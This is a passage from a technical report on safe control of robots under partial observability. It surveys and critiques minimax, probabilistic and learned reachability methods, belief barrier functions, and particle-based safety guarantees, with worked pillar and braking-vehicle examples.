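To prove this, suppose a measurement-based strategy guarantees a margin $m$ for the whole set, and let $x$ be any state in the set. A controller that knows the exact state can imitate the strategy. At each step it picks a permitted measurement error, computes the reading that would result, and issues the command the strategy prescribes for that reading. The strategy guarantees $m$ for every permitted error, so the controller achieves at least $m$ from $x$, and hence $V_k(x) \ge m$. This holds for every such strategy and every state in the set, which proves the inequality.

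The inequality is strict when no single measurement-based strategy achieves the smallest $V$ in every member, as happens when two states need different commands and the robot can't tell the states apart in time. For the braking vehicle the two sides are equal, because full braking is best in every state.

They can differ even if the robot knows its current state exactly. Suppose the robot is on the pillar's centre line, 0.6 seconds from reaching the pillar, and a gust then pushes it 0.2 m to one side. A controller that knows which side can still clear the pillar by 0.3 m, but one that never finds out may steer the wrong way.

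Together with the last section, the inequality puts $J$ between two functions that a designer can compute over the state space alone. A verified controller $\pi$ is one of the strategies that the maximum in $J$ covers, so

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} V_\pi(x) \;\le\; J(\mathcal{X}) \;\le\; \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} V(x).$$

For a robot two seconds before the pillar and within 0.2 m of the centre line, a simple controller that always moves right guarantees 1.3 m of clearance. Exact knowledge would guarantee 1.5 m, so no measurement-based controller can improve on the simple controller's guarantee by more than 0.2 m. These two clearances are lower and upper bounds on the best guarantee a measurement-based controller can achieve. The exact problem needs solving only where the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive.

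### Waiting for a measurement

The robot 0.2 m from the centre line, on an unknown side, and 0.6 seconds from the pillar falls into this gap. Its bounds are −0.1 and 0.3 m.

Now suppose that a sensor will reveal the side after $t$ seconds. The robot drives straight ahead until then and afterwards moves outwards at 1 m/s for the remaining $0.6 - t$ seconds. It reaches the pillar $0.8 - t$ metres from the centre line, so its margin is

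$$J = 0.3 - t.$$

If the measurement comes at 0.1 seconds, the robot clears the pillar by 0.2 m. It still clears the pillar as long as the measurement comes before 0.3 seconds. After 0.4 seconds, waiting is no better than guessing a side at the start, and $J$ stays at −0.1.

Simpler tests get this example wrong in both directions. A backup manoeuvre simulated without future measurements fails the test at 0.6 seconds, even if a measurement is due in time to save the robot. GUARDIAN's one-step test has the opposite fault. After 0.1 seconds of driving straight ahead, $V$ is still 0.2 in both states, so the test allows it, and keeps allowing it until nearly 0.3 seconds have passed, whether or not a measurement will ever come. The test uses $V$ at the next step, and $V$ presupposes that the robot will know its exact state from then on. (GUARDIAN's theorem avoids this problem by excluding such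 obstacles.)

In a worst-case problem, a measurement is only as useful as its least helpful reading. If the sensor measures the sideways position with an error below 0.2 m, no reading fits both −0.2 m and +0.2 m, so one measurement determines the side. If the error can reach 0.2 m, a reading of zero fits both. In the worst case the sensor reads zero every time, so $J$ is −0.1 even if such readings almost never occur.

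### From target tubes to infinite-dimensional equations

*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces minimax control, which optimises the worst case, to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. In their 1971 paper on target tubes, Bertsekas and Rhodes asked when a controller can keep a system's state inside a prescribed set at every step. Working backwards from the last step, they shrink the next target set to the states that no disturbance can push out of it, find all states from which some control reaches the shrunken set, and intersect these with the current target set. If the state is in the resulting tube, the controller can keep it within the targets; otherwise, disturbances can force it out. This construction is the discrete-time version of the safe set and the backward reachable tube.

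That result is exact when the controller measures the state perfectly. With noisy measurements, the paper gives only sufficient conditions, so a system that fails them might still be controllable.

In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) treated noisy measurements more generally. They turned the problem into a sequence of alternating minimisations and maximisations and proposed dynamic programming to solve it. Their "sufficiently informative function" is the counterpart of a sufficient statistic in probability theory, and corresponds to what this report calls an information state. They identified conditions under which the best controller splits into an estimator, which updates this function, and an actuator, which turns it into a command. They say the split makes the controller easier to compute and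 build only for a limited class of problems.

James, Baras and Elliott (1993), in *Output Feedback Risk-Sensitive Control and Differential Games for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, started from a stochastic problem that weights bad outcomes heavily and took a limit in which it becomes a deterministic differential game, which runs in continuous time. They solved both problems with information states. James and Baras (1996), in *Partially Observed Differential Games, Infinite Dimensional HJI Equations, and Nonlinear H∞ Control*, then derived the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation for such games. Its unknown is a function of the information state, which itself has infinitely many dimensions. They proved that the value function solves this equation in the viscosity sense, which allows the function to have kinks. They also proved a verification theorem, which implies that the optimal control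 depends on the measurements only through the information state.

These theorems do not directly cover collision avoidance. H∞ control limits how strongly disturbances are amplified over a whole run, so its criterion accumulates over time, whereas $V$ depends only on the worst moment. Huang and James (2003) come closer in *l∞-Bounded Robustness for Nonlinear Systems*, which uses a criterion that measures peaks. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for controllers that work from measurements.

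When costs accumulate, the information state generally has to record the consistent set and, for each state in it, the worst cost of any past that leads there and fits the measurements. A safety problem requires less information, because the smallest margin in a run is the smaller of its smallest past margin and its smallest future margin. Later commands can change only the future margin, so the robot doesn't have to track which past led to which state.

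Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, connect the two descriptions by relating their information state to the set of states that the measurements allow. Their system produces a set of possible next states for each state and command. The information state becomes the state of a new system, which the controller observes perfectly and in which the next measurement acts as the disturbance. This turns the game with partial information into one with full information, but the new game has an infinite-dimensional state space.

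To avoid solving that game, Baras and Patel tried a form of certainty equivalence. They solve only the problem with exact state knowledge, then find the state that maximizes the sum of the worst past cost and the worst future cost. The controller acts as if this were the true state. They prove that this works if a saddle-point condition holds throughout. In the pillar example, the natural counterpart would be to act on the member of the consistent set with the smallest $V$. The two members tie, and either choice may be wrong. The corresponding saddle-point condition fails because taking the minimum and maximum in one order gives 0.3 and in the other gives −0.1.

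In their numerical example, the controller with exact state knowledge limited the effect of the uncertainty to a factor of 0.145. When the controller used the pessimistic estimate instead, they had to raise the limit to 0.475 before the condition held consistently in repeated simulations. The example doesn't show how much of this loss comes from the noisy measurements and how much from the shortcut, because they did not solve the exact problem.

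### Probabilities and past failures

Worst-case analysis does not account for how often a sensor works. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on either side, and the sensor reveals the side after 0.1 seconds in 90% of runs and never in the rest. A robot that waits for the measurement, and guesses if none comes, avoids the pillar in 95% of runs, compared with 50% for one that commits to a side at the start. Worst-case analysis still favours committing at the start, because a wrong guess then leaves the robot 0.1 m short of clearing the pillar, rather than 0.2 m short after waiting.

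Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, compute strategies that maximise the probability of safety. A stochastic hybrid system combines continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete modes, such as a heater being on or off, and both can change at random. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the allowed region, meaning all states outside the failure set. The objective is

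$$\Pr[\,x_0,\dots,x_T \in \mathcal{A}\,] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \prod_{k=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}_{\mathcal{A}}(x_k) \right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\mathcal{A}}$ is 1 inside the allowed region and 0 outside. One failure makes the whole product zero, so a lower bound on this expectation is a trajectory-level guarantee.

The usual information state in probabilistic control is the belief, the distribution of the present state given the measurements. It is sufficient when costs add up over time, but it may not be when they multiply. For example, suppose a robot is to the left of a pillar with probability 60% and to the right with probability 40%. Moving left avoids the pillar only if the robot is on the left, and moving right only if it is on the right. If the robot is on the left, there is also a 50% chance that it has already touched a cable it must never touch, without the sensors detecting it. The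 probability of a run without any failure is therefore 40% if the robot moves right and 30% if it moves left. A choice based on the belief alone would still be to move left, because that avoids the pillar with probability 60% and the belief does not include past contact with the cable.

Lesser and Oishi therefore use the joint probability of being in state $x$ now and having stayed in the allowed region at every earlier step. If $\sigma_k$ is its density, the update after command $u$ and reading $y$ is

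$$\sigma_{k+1}(x') = \frac{p(y \mid x')}{p(y \mid \sigma_k,u)} \int_{\mathcal{A}} p(x' \mid x,u)\, \sigma_k(x)\, dx.$$

This update integrates only over $\mathcal{A}$, so it drops every trajectory that has failed, whereas the ordinary Bayesian update integrates over all states. In the example, $\sigma$ has weight 0.3 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Adding a binary variable to the state to record whether the run has failed has the same effect. If the robot notices every failure immediately, the ordinary belief is enough because it contains no failed trajectories.

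Unlike the consistent-set recursion, the estimator in this formulation depends on where the obstacles are. The objective also does not penalize a second collision, so a designer who wants the robot to avoid the pillar even after touching the cable needs a different one.

### Five decisions about one heater

To compute the best strategy, Lesser and Oishi use the fact that a fixed plan, with a first command and a further plan for each possible reading, has a certain probability of success $\alpha(x)$ from each state. For an uncertain state, that probability is the average of $\alpha$ weighted by $\sigma$. The value function is therefore the best of many such averages,

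$$V^{\text{prob}}_k(\sigma) = \sup_{\alpha \in \Gamma_k} \int \alpha(x)\,\sigma(x)\,dx,$$

where $\Gamma_k$ contains one function for each plan that could be optimal.

With two commands and 16 possible readings, there are two plans one step before the end, 131,072 two steps before, and more than $10^{82}$ three steps before. Lesser and Oishi therefore sample 40 information states at each step and keep only the plans that are best for those states. Leaving out plans cannot raise the maximum, so the result is a lower bound. They also group the readings into a finite number of intervals in a way that preserves this bound.

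They still need a finite description of $\sigma$, and they compare two. The first divides the allowed region into cells and combines everything outside it into a single state that the system can never leave, so $\sigma$ becomes a list of numbers. The error is at most proportional to the cell size. The second represents $\sigma$ as a weighted sum of Gaussians. Cutting $\sigma$ off at the edge of the allowed region would destroy this form, so they replace the indicator function $\mathbf{1}_{\mathcal{A}}$ with a sum of Gaussians too. The product of two Gaussians is a Gaussian, so every update preserves the form.

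However, the number of Gaussians grows quickly. By their formula, with two modes and 10 Gaussians for the indicator function, the count grows by a factor of 20 at each step, from one to 3.2 million in five steps. Merging similar Gaussians keeps the count at or below 30. The approximation is also poorest at the edges of the allowed region, where the sum of smooth curves oscillates around the indicator function's sharp jump.

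The test problem is a thermostat that has to keep a room between 17.5 and 22 °C for five time steps. It has exact information about whether the heater is on, but its temperature readings are noisy and the heater doesn't always switch when commanded. At 20 °C, the room cools by about 0.23 °C per step with the heater off and warms by about 0.57 °C with it on, plus random variation. The table gives the computation times for different spacings between the readings.

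| Representation of $\sigma$ | Readings 1 °C apart | 0.5 °C apart | 0.1 °C apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of 0.1 °C | 51 s | 205 s | 1,600 s |
| Cells of 0.01 °C | 8,961 s | 15,344 s | 108,591 s |
| Gaussians, 10 for the indicator | 366 s | 1,626 s | – |
| Gaussians, 30 for the indicator | 1,865 s | 5,586 s | – |

The slowest run took 30 hours to plan five decisions about one heater. But all versions led to nearly the same first decision, to leave the heater off if the expected temperature was above about 18.7 °C. Finer cells and more Gaussians changed the safety probabilities only slightly. Lesser and Oishi conclude that a good policy may not need a fine approximation, though a thermostat with one threshold is an easy case.

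The safety probabilities are less reliable than the policy. The lower bound applies to the approximated problem, whose safety probability can exceed the true one. Lesser and Oishi warn that this may happen with cells, because the finer cells gave lower probabilities than the coarse ones. The Gaussian version generally gave lower estimates, but its $\alpha$ functions are not guaranteed to stay below one or to be zero outside the allowed region. A certificate would have to subtract the proven error bound from the computed probability.

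They considered both methods usable for a few modes and at most two or three continuous state variables, and expected better solvers to help.

### How many numbers an information state needs

A general set or probability distribution over continuous states has no finite description. Dividing the state space into cells makes the problem finite but still very large. A grid of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ subsets, about $10^{30}$, and any of them might be the consistent set.

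Simple shapes need fewer numbers. A box in $n$ dimensions needs $2n$, an upper and a lower limit for each state variable. A Gaussian needs $n$ numbers for its mean and $n(n+1)/2$ for its covariance, which is symmetric. An ellipsoid, which Bertsekas and Rhodes used to approximate their target tubes, needs as many numbers as a Gaussian to describe its centre and shape.

| State variables $n$ | Box | Gaussian or ellipsoid |
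|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 27 |
| 12 | 24 | 90 |

A value function over Gaussians for a robot with three state variables is a function of nine numbers. At 31 grid points per dimension, storing one copy takes about 26 trillion cells and 106 terabytes, compared with 29,791 cells for $V$.

Enclosing the consistent set in a larger, simpler one is safe, because a strategy that works for the larger set also works for the smaller one. But it can waste most of the margin. For example, the smallest interval containing the offsets −0.2 and +0.2 m also contains the centre line. If the sensor reveals the exact position after 0.1 seconds, a robot on the centre line can move only 0.5 m sideways before it reaches the pillar, which leaves no margin. The value falls from 0.2 to 0, and the robot counts as unsafe because of a position its measurements had already ruled out. A Gaussian fitted to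 the same two offsets peaks at that position.

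## Reachability over Gaussian beliefs

A value function over Gaussian beliefs takes nine inputs for a robot with three uncertain state variables, which is too many for a grid but not for DeepReach. Paudel and Borquez train such a function by defining the reachability game over the output of the robot's estimator instead of the true state. The control can then depend only on quantities available to the robot, so the designer does not have to fix the controller in advance.

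### The estimator as part of the dynamics

The designer fixes the estimator in advance. It reports an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the uncertain state variables and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Together with any variables $x^{\text{known}}$ that the robot measures accurately, such as a drone's tilt, they form the belief

$$b = (x^{\text{known}},\, \hat{x},\, \Sigma).$$

A Kalman filter running in continuous time changes the estimate and the covariance according to

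$$\dot{\hat{x}} = f(\hat{x},u) + K e, \qquad K = \Sigma C^{\top} R^{-1},$$

$$\dot{\Sigma} = A\Sigma + \Sigma A^{\top} + Q - \Sigma C^{\top} R^{-1} C\, \Sigma.$$

The matrix $C$ relates the state to the measurement $y$, and $e = y - C\hat{x}$ is the innovation. The matrix $A$ describes how small errors change as the system moves, $Q$ gives the strength of the random disturbances to the motion, and $R$ gives the strength of the measurement noise. An extended Kalman filter applies the same equations to a nonlinear model by linearising it at the current estimate.

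The second line is the Riccati equation. Its first two terms propagate the existing uncertainty through the motion, $Q$ adds uncertainty, and the last term subtracts the uncertainty that measurements remove. Because this equation is part of the dynamics, the value function accounts for how uncertain the robot will be later, including the effect of future measurements.

Suppose the braking vehicle knows its speed and estimates its distance to the wall. The variance $\sigma^2$ of that distance changes at the rate $q - \sigma^4/r$. With $q$ and $r$ both 0.01 (in metres and seconds), the variance settles at 0.01 m², a standard deviation of 10 cm.

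### The innovation as an adversary

The robot cannot predict the next innovation, so Paudel and Borquez let an adversary choose it from a box:

$$|e_i| \le \kappa\sqrt{S_{ii}}, \qquad S = C\Sigma C^{\top} + R.$$

The designer chooses $\kappa$, usually 2 or 3. The Hamiltonian now takes the best control against the worst physical disturbance and the worst innovation in the box. When the estimate is precise, the gain $K$ is small and the innovation has little effect. With no initial uncertainty and no motion noise, the innovation has no effect and the game reduces to the ordinary one.

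For the vehicle, $\kappa = 3$ gives a box of ±0.42 m. The gain is 1 per second, so the adversary can move the estimated position towards the wall at 0.42 m/s.

The robot must also keep its estimate away from obstacles by a distance that depends on the current uncertainty. Write $\hat{p}$ for the estimated position and $\Sigma_p$ for its part of the covariance. The new failure function is

$$l_b(b) = l(\hat{p}) - \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_p)},$$

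where the square root of the largest eigenvalue is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. This formula assumes that $l$ changes by at most one metre per metre, as a signed distance does.

The vehicle's wall therefore grows by 0.3 m. At 2 m/s, a horizon of one second just covers the stop, and

$$V = \hat{p} - 1 - 0.42 - 0.3 = \hat{p} - 1.72.$$

With exact knowledge, the vehicle could start braking 1 m from the wall. A fixed margin of three standard deviations would increase that distance to 1.3 m, and the worst-case innovation adds another 0.42 m.

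### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that $V(b,t) > 0$ and that, given the belief, the position error $\tilde{p} = p - \hat{p}$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_p$. Then the probability that the robot is outside the failure set at time $t$ satisfies

$$\Pr[\,l(p) > 0 \mid b\,] \ge \Pr[\,\chi^2_n \le \kappa^2\,],$$

where $n$ is the number of position coordinates and $\chi^2_n$ is the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard normal variables. The proof has four steps:

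1. $V$ is the smallest value of $l_b$ from now on, so $V \le l_b$. Hence $l_b(b) > 0$, which means $l(\hat{p}) > \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_p)}$.
2. The rescaled error $w = \Sigma_p^{-1/2}\tilde{p}$ is standard normal. If $\|w\| \le \kappa$, then $\|\tilde{p}\| \le \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_p)}$.
3. In that case $l(p) \ge l(\hat{p}) - \|\tilde{p}\| > 0$, so the robot is outside the failure set.
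4. The probability that $\|w\| \le \kappa$ is the right-hand side of the theorem.

In two dimensions that probability is $1 - e^{-\kappa^2/2}$, or 98.9% for $\kappa = 3$ and 86.5% for $\kappa = 2$. For $\kappa = 3$ it is 99.7% in one dimension and 97.1% in three. The bound can be loose. In front of a flat wall, for example, only errors towards the wall matter, so the true risk at $\kappa = 3$ is at most 0.13%.

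The value function enters only in the first step, through $V \le l_b$. Paudel and Borquez's belief equation lacks the term that enforces this inequality, though their ordinary equation includes it. A robot could get the same 98.9% guarantee at any instant by checking that $l_b$ is positive, without solving a game. Solving the game is meant to keep $l_b$ positive in future, but the guarantee still applies to each instant separately.

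### What it takes to keep V positive

The fallback control keeps $V$ positive only if every innovation stays in the box. But the theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so an innovation can fall outside any finite box. Paudel and Borquez call the box deliberately conservative, because the adversary may pick the most harmful innovation at every instant.

That is true of slow drift but not of sudden jumps. In a continuous-time filter, $r$ measures noise per unit of time. At 100 sensor readings a second, $r = 0.01$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 m per reading, so about two thirds of the innovations fall outside the box of ±0.42 m. Most of them cancel out, and their combined effect on the estimate after $t$ seconds has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{t}$ metres, whereas the box allows a shift of $0.42\,t$ metres. After one second, three standard deviations come to 0.3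 m, and the box allows 0.42 m. After a tenth of a second, they come to 9.5 cm, but the box allows only 4.2 cm. $V$ can therefore fall below zero even while the robot applies the best control.

The adversary can also push the estimate in the same direction for as long as the game lasts. Even if the vehicle has stopped 5 m from the wall, a run of worst-case innovations moves its estimated position into the enlarged wall in about 11 seconds. If the horizon were extended until $V$ stopped changing, this vehicle would have no safe beliefs. Paudel and Borquez use a one-second horizon in all their studies, while the simulated runs last five to eight seconds. Even if every innovation stayed in the box, a one-second value function would guarantee safety only for the next second.

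### Results in simulation

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with a plain reachability filter that treats the estimate as exact, and with the same plain filter plus one of two fixed margins. The smaller margin was $\kappa$ times the steady-state standard deviation, and the larger one covered greater uncertainty. They also tested a belief barrier function, described below. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

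| Filter | Pursuit, initial variance 0.001 | Pursuit, initial variance 0.05 | Quadrotor, κ = 2 | Quadrotor, κ = 3 | Car, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 25.4 | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Plain | 30.4 | 24.3 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Plain, smaller margin | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Plain, larger margin | 7.2 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief barrier | 7.7 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 0 | 0 |

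In the pursuit problem, Air3D, two vehicles both move at 0.75 m/s. The evader knows their relative heading but estimates the pursuer's relative position, which gives a belief described by six numbers. The pursuer knows the true state and always turns in the direction that is worst for the evader under the plain value function. Each entry in the table comes from 7,500 five-second runs with $\kappa = 3$, with 500 noise samples for each of 15 starting positions.

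The plain filter barely helped because it engaged too late, when the pursuer was already close. The fixed margins failed because corrections to the estimate used them up during the encounter, even under the best control. The estimation-aware filter engaged within 0.16 to 0.63 seconds on average and cut the collision rate from 25–31% without a filter to 0.1–2.5%. The highest rate exceeds the theorem's 1.1% without contradicting it, because that bound applies to a single instant.

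The filter intervened in 91–100% of the runs. Paudel and Borquez attribute this to the worst-case innovations and deliberately large sensor noise. The steady-state standard deviation was 0.22 m, almost as large as the collision radius of 0.25 m. The starting positions probably contributed too, because they all lay just 0.3 m outside this filter's backward reachable tube. That tube grows with the initial uncertainty, so the more uncertain runs started further apart. This would explain why those runs had fewer collisions even without a filter.

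On average, the tube covered 14 to 37 times the area of the plain tube, depending on the uncertainty. It would have grown without limit as the horizon lengthened. The worst-case innovation can shift the estimate at about 0.95 m/s along each axis, which is faster than the evader can drive away.

In the second study, a planar quadrotor flew past an obstacle of 0.5 m radius in worst-case wind. Its tilt and velocity were known, and its position was estimated with an H∞ filter, which is designed for unknown disturbances instead of random noise. This filter computes an upper bound on the error covariance. The theorem still holds with an upper bound, because a smaller true covariance only makes the error more likely to lie within the assumed region.

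In 2,000 runs per setting, the estimation-aware filter collided in 1.55% of runs at $\kappa = 2$ and in none at $\kappa = 3$, though the latter is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.19%. The larger fixed margin had no collisions at either setting. At $\kappa = 3$ it engaged 1.63 m from the obstacle's centre, compared with 1.41 m for the estimation-aware filter, and altered the commands by 23% more in total. At $\kappa = 2$ it engaged at 1.38 m. A well-chosen fixed margin can therefore perform nearly as well as the estimation-aware filter, at least in this study, where the covariance started at its steady state and never changed.

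The third study is a better test of changing uncertainty. A car moving at a fixed 1 m/s measures its position from a radio beacon, with noise that grows with distance from the beacon. It never measures its heading. The car starts near the beacon and drives away past an obstacle. Its route affects how well it knows its position, which a later section discusses as a reason to move. The uncertainty effectively enlarges the obstacle by about 0.3 m near the beacon and up to 1.2 m far from it.

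Collisions occurred in 61.3% of 2,000 runs with the plain filter and in none with the estimation-aware filter. The larger margin, 1.47 m, also prevented every collision, but it intervened from the start and was active in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter, which altered the commands 36% less. The smaller margin, 0.67 m, altered the commands even less than the estimation-aware filter did, but led to three collisions, too few to distinguish it reliably from a filter with none.

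### Checking the network against a grid

The learned value function is itself an approximation. Paudel and Borquez checked it for the pursuit problem in the special case where the position is equally uncertain in every direction. The uncertainty then stays equal in every direction, so one number describes the covariance and a grid solver can handle the remaining four dimensions.

The network marked 8.5% of the grid solution's unsafe set as safe at the smallest variance, and 4–5% at the others. Averaged over the headings tested, the two boundaries were up to about 0.1 m apart, and the filter's margin of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ may not always cover this gap.

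The robot can compute $l_b$ directly from its belief, so it can check the condition behind the 98.9% without relying on the network. But where the network's value is wrongly positive, the adversary can force the belief into the enlarged failure set. There the filter may intervene too late, and there is no proof that $l_b$ will stay positive. The collision rates include the effect of such errors, but only for the situations simulated. Paudel and Borquez did not compare the nine-dimensional networks with a grid, and they mention methods for certifying learned tubes but do not apply one.

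### Belief barrier functions

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, avoid the game by writing down a barrier over beliefs. If the safe positions lie on one side of a flat boundary, $a^{\top}x \ge c$ with a unit vector $a$, the barrier is

$$h(b) = a^{\top}\hat{x} - c - k_\delta\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\,a}.$$

The factor $k_\delta$ is 2.33 for a risk of $\delta = 1\%$ and 1.28 for 10%. Under a Gaussian belief, $h \ge 0$ holds exactly when the state is on the safe side with probability at least $1-\delta$, so this condition is also a pointwise guarantee.

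The square root includes only the uncertainty in the direction of the boundary. Suppose a drone's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m towards a wall and 0.4 m along it. At 1% risk, the barrier keeps the estimated position at least 0.23 m from the wall, while the enlarged failure set of Paudel and Borquez requires 1.2 m at $\kappa = 3$.

Between measurements, the belief changes smoothly and its covariance follows the Riccati equation without the last term. When a measurement arrives, the mean jumps by an amount that no command can influence. The safety filter is fast enough to run up to 1,000 times a second, and Vahs and colleagues tested it on a small quadrotor in wind.

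In Paudel and Borquez's car study, these jumps at measurement updates pushed the belief below the barrier in 78% of the runs, even while a permitted command existed, because the barrier condition they used assumes an innovation of zero. In 13% of time steps, no command was permitted, because turning has no immediate effect on the barrier when the car is heading straight for the obstacle's centre. Paudel and Borquez had adapted the barrier to round obstacles and chosen its gains themselves, so another design might do better.

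### A bound for the whole mission

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) aim for a trajectory-level guarantee. Their robot must reach a goal and avoid a failure set while a separate controller gathers information. They represent the belief by thousands of particles, each a possible state, so it need not be Gaussian. For example, it can represent a robot that may be on either side of the pillar.

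Between two measurements, the safety filter repeats these steps:

1. It moves every particle forward under the current command, with its own random disturbance, and records how close that particle has come to failure.
2. It ranks the particles by this record and keeps the safest $\lceil (N+1)(1-\bar\delta) \rceil$ of the $N$ particles.
3. It applies the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition for all the particles it kept.

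If such a command always exists, none of these particles fails. Conformal prediction then gives a probability of at least $1-\bar\delta$ that the true state stays safe throughout the interval between the measurements. When the pillar is equally likely to be in either position, there may be no command that works for 99% of the particles, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

For a mission with $M$ intervals, Vahs and colleagues state the bound

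$$\Pr[\text{no failure during the mission}] \ge (1-\bar\delta)^M.$$

At five measurements a second, a ten-second mission has 50 intervals. If the safety guarantee is 99% per interval, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for the whole mission is 61%. In one task, the robot had to locate itself by bumping into walls and didn't move at all until the per-interval guarantee was lowered to 90%, which reduces the mission bound to 0.5%. A 99% guarantee for the mission would require a risk of 0.02% per interval, and conformal prediction then needs about 5,000 particles.

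The proof multiplies the intervals' safety probabilities, which requires each interval to be safe with probability $1-\bar\delta$ given that all earlier ones were safe. The theorem for a single interval does not establish this. Adding the risks needs no such condition but gives a weaker guarantee of $1 - M\bar\delta$, or 50% instead of 61%.

The method assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles. It also assumes that a valid barrier exists for a robot that knows its state, and that a measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. Vahs and colleagues report no violations of this last assumption in their simulations or experiments, but it excludes the jumps that the innovation box was meant to cover. The proof also treats the particles' trajectories as independent, although the same command steers all the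 particles and is computed from all of them.

The practical results are much better than the bounds. In 100 simulated runs of each of two tasks, the robot reached the goal without a failure in 99% and 95% of runs, while the best planner based on tree search did so in 56% and 0%. In the bumping task, where the bound was 0.5%, the robot stayed safe in 87–97% of runs, depending on the settings. A floating test platform for space robots also reached its goal, using 8,000 particles and running the safety filter 50 times a second.

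### Planning on the mean for linear systems

For linear models with Gaussian noise, the covariance does not depend on the commands or the readings, so a designer can compute it for the whole mission in advance. *Filter-Based Abstractions for Safe Planning of Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) uses this to plan on the belief mean alone. At each step $k$, the method enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by a distance $\varepsilon_k$, chosen so that the error stays within $\varepsilon_k$ in every state variable with probability $1-\beta$.

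The innovation then moves the mean at random, and the method uses the innovation's actual distribution instead of assuming the worst case. Badings and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute the probability of moving from one region to another under each action. Since they can only approximate these probabilities, they allow an error of one percentage point either way. A model checker then finds the plan with the highest guaranteed probability $\eta$ that the mean reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles.

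The paper states that the result carries over to the true state with confidence $(1-\beta)^N$ for $N$ steps, which is 89% for 12 steps at $\beta = 1\%$. The proof treats the steps as independent, but estimation errors persist from one step to the next. Adding up the risks of the individual steps gives a bound that doesn't require independence. Over twelve steps, these risks can lower the probability of success by about 12 percentage points, so a plan with $\eta = 0.992$ is still guaranteed to succeed with a probability of roughly 87%. This guarantee applies to the trajectory as a whole, but covers only the discrete steps and not the motion between them.

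On a drone model with six state variables, the calculation took 41 to 52 minutes. With little motion noise, the guaranteed probability for the mean was about 0.99, and all 1,000 simulated flights succeeded. With more noise, the guaranteed probability fell to between 0.62 and 0.73, although at least 98% of the flights succeeded. The method would not suit the car with the beacon because the car's covariance depends on its route.

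### When the estimator is overconfident

Each of these guarantees relies on the reported uncertainty being correct. Paudel and Borquez assume that $\Sigma$ is the true error covariance or an upper bound on it. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, the probability in their guarantee falls from 98.9% to 67.5%, and the belief barrier's risk at a flat wall rises from 1% to 12%. Vahs and colleagues leave the mismatch between the modelled and the true belief to future work.

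Linearisation is a common cause of overconfidence in an extended Kalman filter. The filter in the beacon study can also be overconfident because it computes the noise level at the car's estimated position. If the car is 3 m from the beacon but the filter estimates 2 m, it assumes half the true noise. In the pursuit study, the simulated noise was as strong as the filter assumed, so the results provide little evidence about estimators with the wrong noise model.

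Readings far from their predictions don't change the covariance, because the Riccati equation doesn't contain the innovation. A separate monitor could compare the innovations with their expected spread, but it would miss a constant bias. If the braking vehicle's range sensor reads 0.3 m too long, the estimate settles 0.3 m too far from the wall, and the innovations then average zero again. The filter's standard deviation is still 10 cm. When the estimate reaches the edge of the enlarged wall, the probability that the vehicle has already hit the real wall is about 50%, not the 0.13% that this standard deviation implies.

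The theorem permits a designer to report a larger covariance on purpose, but the designer has to know how much larger. The method of Badings and colleagues has the same weakness, because it computes every $\varepsilon_k$ from the assumed noise before the mission starts. Particles avoid the Gaussian assumption but can also be overconfident. If the robot is left of the pillar but resampling has removed every particle there, the filter can choose a command that is safe for all the remaining particles but steers the robot into the pillar.

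## Value functions that take observations as input

The value functions described so far take a state or a belief as input, which other software has to compute first. A robot can instead feed its sensor data directly into a learned value function. There are two versions of this idea.

The first approach replaces the map with a laser scan $o$. A network computes $V(x,o)$, where $x$ is the robot's position and heading relative to where it took the scan. Unlike the parameter-conditioned functions described earlier, this network doesn't need a list of obstacles.

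In the second approach, an encoder $E$ compresses camera images and other readings into a latent vector, a list of numbers $z = E(o)$, and a network computes $V(z)$. The latent vector replaces both the state and the map, so the designer doesn't have to choose state variables. A filter can then guard against failures such as spilling, which have no obvious signed distance.

### Two worlds with the same scan

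The braking vehicle drives at 2 m/s, and its scanner detects an object 2 m ahead. The vehicle needs 1 m and one second to stop. If the object is a stationary box, the vehicle stops 1 m short of it, so $V = 1$. If the object is a trolley rolling towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, it covers 1.5 m in that second, so $V = -0.5$ and they collide before the vehicle has stopped.

The two scans are identical, so a filter that uses only the current scan makes the same decision in both worlds. It either lets the vehicle hit the trolley or brakes too early for the box. A single scan is therefore not an information state. A second scan 0.1 seconds later would distinguish the two worlds, because the distance falls by 0.2 m in one and by 0.35 m in the other.

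In a static world, a scan omits whatever the robot saw earlier but can't see now. A filter could treat everything outside the current scan as an obstacle, but the free space would then shrink whenever a pillar blocked the view, and earlier safe sets would no longer be reliable.

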